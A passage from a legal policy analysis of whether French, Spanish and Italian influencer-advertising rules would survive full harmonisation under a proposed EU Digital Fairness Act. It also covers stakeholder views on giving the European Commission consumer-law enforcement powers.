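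| National rule | Would it survive? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| French labels for paid promotion of products | No | Article 11(1) would prescribe the words |
| French labels for paid promotion of causes | Probably | The DFA's definition covers only products |
| French ban on promoting cosmetic surgery | Probably | It protects health |
| French limits on promoting risky investments | Probably | The DFA would allow stricter rules on financial services |
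| French written contracts | Unclear | They concern contract law but also serve to protect consumers |
| French joint liability for damage | Probably | It concerns who pays compensation |
| Spanish register and media rules | Probably | They rest on audiovisual law |
| Italian code for large influencers | Mostly | It rests largely on audiovisual law |

French law accepts equivalent wording in advertising labels, while Article 11(1) of the DFA names only two terms. An influencer who used a third term could therefore comply with French law but breach the DFA, which would take priority. France could keep a separate labelling rule for paid posts that promote causes, such as an appeal for a charity.

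**Product bans.** The best precedent for France's ban on influencers promoting cosmetic surgery is *Vanderborght* (C-339/15, 2017). The Court of Justice held that the UCPD did not prevent Belgium from banning adverts for dental care, because the ban protected public health. But it also held that the E-Commerce Directive did not allow a complete ban on dentists' online advertising. The French ban has a better chance of surviving because it is narrower, applying to influencers rather than to everything a clinic publishes online.

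The E-Commerce Directive also limits the French ban. In November 2023 the Court ruled that a member state may not impose general rules of this kind on online services established in other member states, though it may take measures against a particular service under certain conditions. An influencer who moved from Lille to Brussels might therefore escape the ban and still reach the same followers.

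If Article 11(4) covers national advertising bans, the French ban would survive full harmonisation. Consumer authorities and competitors could also enforce it with the DFA's remedies, which would add a second set of penalties.

**Written contracts.** A contract between a brand and an influencer is not a consumer contract, so France can argue that its rules on the contract's form fall outside the DFA's scope. These rules also protect influencers, who otherwise might not know when they will be paid or who owns their videos. But Service-Public says that the 2023 law aims to combat deceptive commercial practices, which is also the DFA's purpose.

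Article 11(6) would not require a contract, whereas France requires a written one for deals above €1,000. A brand that trained and checked its influencers but had no written contract might comply with the DFA and still have a void agreement in France. A court could treat the French rule as an extra consumer protection duty that full harmonisation forbids. The better view is that France can keep the rule, because its main sanction is to void the agreement between the two businesses, which doesn't make the post unfair to consumers.

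France's March 2026 decree on publicly funded training is harder to classify. If its purpose is to help people choose a course, it adds to the information that EU law requires in adverts, and France may have to withdraw it. France could keep the decree if its purpose is to stop fraud against the public purse, because it would then protect taxpayers rather than consumers. It would be wise for France to state this second purpose clearly if it wants to keep the decree.

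Spain and Italy are in a stronger position because the AVMSD, the EU's audiovisual media law, expressly lets member states impose stricter rules on media services under their jurisdiction. *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer et al., 2026) also reports that existing EU acts would take precedence over the DFA where they overlap. Its examples are the DSA and the planned EU KIDS Act, but the same principle should help rules that implement the AVMSD.

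However, calling a national rule media law does not exempt it from EU consumer law. In *Mediaprint* (C-540/08, 2010), the Court of Justice considered an Austrian ban on selling newspapers and other products with free gifts. Austria argued that the ban also protected press diversity, but the Court held that the UCPD still applied. If Spain abolished its thresholds and applied every advertising rule for broadcasters to anyone who posts online, a court might ask whether it was using media law to get around the DFA.

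Large influencers covered by the current national regimes would have to follow both those rules and the DFA. An Italian influencer with 600,000 followers would have to use the DFA's wording even if AGCOM accepted another label, and would still have to comply with AGCOM's code on copyright and minors. One with 3,000 followers would only have to follow the DFA and the general law. Small influencers with a few brand deals would gain most from uniform rules, because they are the least likely to have a lawyer who can compare national laws.

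Rules on evidence could also continue to differ between countries. The UCPD leaves the burden of proof largely to national law, so Germany could probably keep its presumption that an influencer received something for promoting another business. The same unlabelled tag might then lead to a fine in Germany but not in a country where the authority had to prove that the influencer had received something.

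### Who wants the Commission to enforce consumer law?

Agence Europe's *EU27 call on Commission to strengthen consumer protection against misleading online practices* (2026) reports that the Council called for greater protection of consumers online in February 2026. That call does not commit any government to letting the Commission impose fines, let alone to giving up its own influencer laws. France has the most to lose, since it has spent three years amending its law and writing decrees to implement it.

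At a hearing in April, a senior Commission official said European regulators wanted fining powers to support the national system (Newman, 2026, *EU regulators seek more powers to enforce consumer protection laws*). The official was also concerned about illegal and harmful imports, and a representative of the Chinese shopping platform Temu spoke at the same hearing. The case for central enforcement is based more on concerns about large online shops than about influencers.

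Consumer organisations strongly support giving the Commission enforcement powers. BEUC's *Modernising Consumer Protection Enforcement in the EU* (2025) argues that relying only on national authorities is inefficient when an infringement affects several countries. Euroconsumers (2026), a group of national consumer organisations, calls enforcement powers for the Commission its "overriding priority" and complains of slow procedures and inconsistent national decisions. Its examples include long disputes over Ryanair and airlines' charges for hand luggage. ECC-Net's *Strengthening cross-border enforcement by revising Consumer Protection Cooperation (CPC)* (2026), from the network of centres that help consumers with cross-border purchases, also reports that enforcement is fragmented and slow.

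Businesses disagree about enforcement. EuroCommerce supports a stronger role for the Commission in certain EU-wide cases, even though it was among the retail associations that warned against new burdens after the DFA came out. CCIA Europe (2025), which represents technology companies, saw no need for further legislation and preferred joint training and clearer procedures for the existing network. DIGITALEUROPE (2025) wanted an updated enforcement strategy instead of a DFA, with more money, technology and staff for national authorities. Retailers that compete with cheap foreign sellers have an interest in central enforcement, while some large technology companies could be among the first the Commission fines.

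The technology groups have a point about staff. However high the maximum fine, the Commission's new power would do little about an influencer who fails to tell followers in one country that posts are adverts. Euroconsumers (2025) reports that its Italian member, Altroconsumo, found influencers widely promoting diet pills, teas and meal replacements without disclosure. It says its members' complaints about this and other problems too often lead to no action. If one company sold the pills in 20 countries, the Commission might take the case. Otherwise the complaint would go back to a national authority, which would need enough investigators to look at the posts.
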